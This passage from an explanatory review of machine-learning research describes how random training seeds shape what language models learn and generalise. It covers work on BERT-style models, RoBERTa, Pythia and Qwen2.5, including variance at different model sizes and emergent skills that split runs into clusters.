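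Next, the researchers trained two of the poor models to match the activations of one hidden layer in one of the best models, before and during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed cities rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor models to match the good model's output probabilities on the pre-training text, accuracy stayed at about 7%, even though the models agreed with it on more predictions. As a control, they trained the poor models to keep their own original activations, which did not help either.

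Copying the hidden layer closed only part of the gap, since the best models scored at least 40%. It also helped in a real language model with 160 million parameters, which got 40.3% of unfamiliar questions that combine two facts right, compared with 25.6% for the control. In these experiments, then, the seed affects what the hidden layer encodes about the cities, which affects what the model can learn later, and a threshold isn't the main cause.

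Some of these differences may be detectable before the models are tested on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on new ones. This held even where experiments suggested that the pattern suppressed the behaviour it predicted, so a pattern can help predict a behaviour without causing it.

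### Whether larger models vary less

BERT is old and small by current standards. Larger scale and broader pre-training have made some skills reliable across random seeds, but they have not eliminated the variation between seeds.

In experiments by Juneja and colleagues, RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, did much better than BERT on HANS, and its runs did not form clear groups. Zhou and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variation in HANS accuracy to the variation in MNLI accuracy, adjusting for the size of the test sets. This ratio fell from 15 for the base version of RoBERTa to 10 for the large version, but rose from 11 to 18 for BERT and from 7 to 11 for XLNet, a similar model.

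*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* helps to explain such mixed results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that runs often fall into two clusters, one that has learned a skill and one that hasn't. If a share p of seeds reaches 100% accuracy and the rest stay at 0%, the standard deviation is

100 · √(p(1 − p)) percentage points.

The spread is zero if no seed succeeds, 50 if half do, and still 22 if 95% do. As models grow and p rises from 0 to 1, the spread first widens and then narrows.

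In one experiment, they trained small language models to turn statements into questions, and accuracy varied more between seeds when the models had more layers. For "The dog that can bark has eaten", the correct rule moves "has", the auxiliary of the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". The training questions fitted both rules. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different questions. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed determined which one.

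Zhao and colleagues also found this narrowing in an experiment with two Qwen2.5 models. They replaced each model's last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, and trained each version on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group with accuracy near 0%, which failed to answer in the required format, and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were around or above 25%. However, the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, which may explain some of the improvement. The larger model's runs also split into two groups when the share of multiple-choice questions was lower. In both experiments, the groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the cut-off between right and wrong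 answers did not create them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar narrowing in the Pythia language models, which were trained with ten seeds at each size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The main test used a single prompt, so it shows only that one simple skill becomes reliable and doesn't establish that the models' predictions agree in general.

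van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared the same 50 runs on standard multiple-choice tests. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, and probes for grammar and meaning gave similar results too. Yet agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, this corresponds to a churn of about 37%. These models are weak enough to guess on many questions, so the figure may be much lower for stronger ones.

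Evidence from larger models is sparse because repeated pre-training is expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, for a model with 35 billion parameters, changing the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe did. The largest effect of a data or recipe change was 6.3 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 11 seeds per condition. Other behaviour was stable, and the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, with all three seeds. The model sends each piece of text through only some of its components, and this routing may amplify the differences between seeds.
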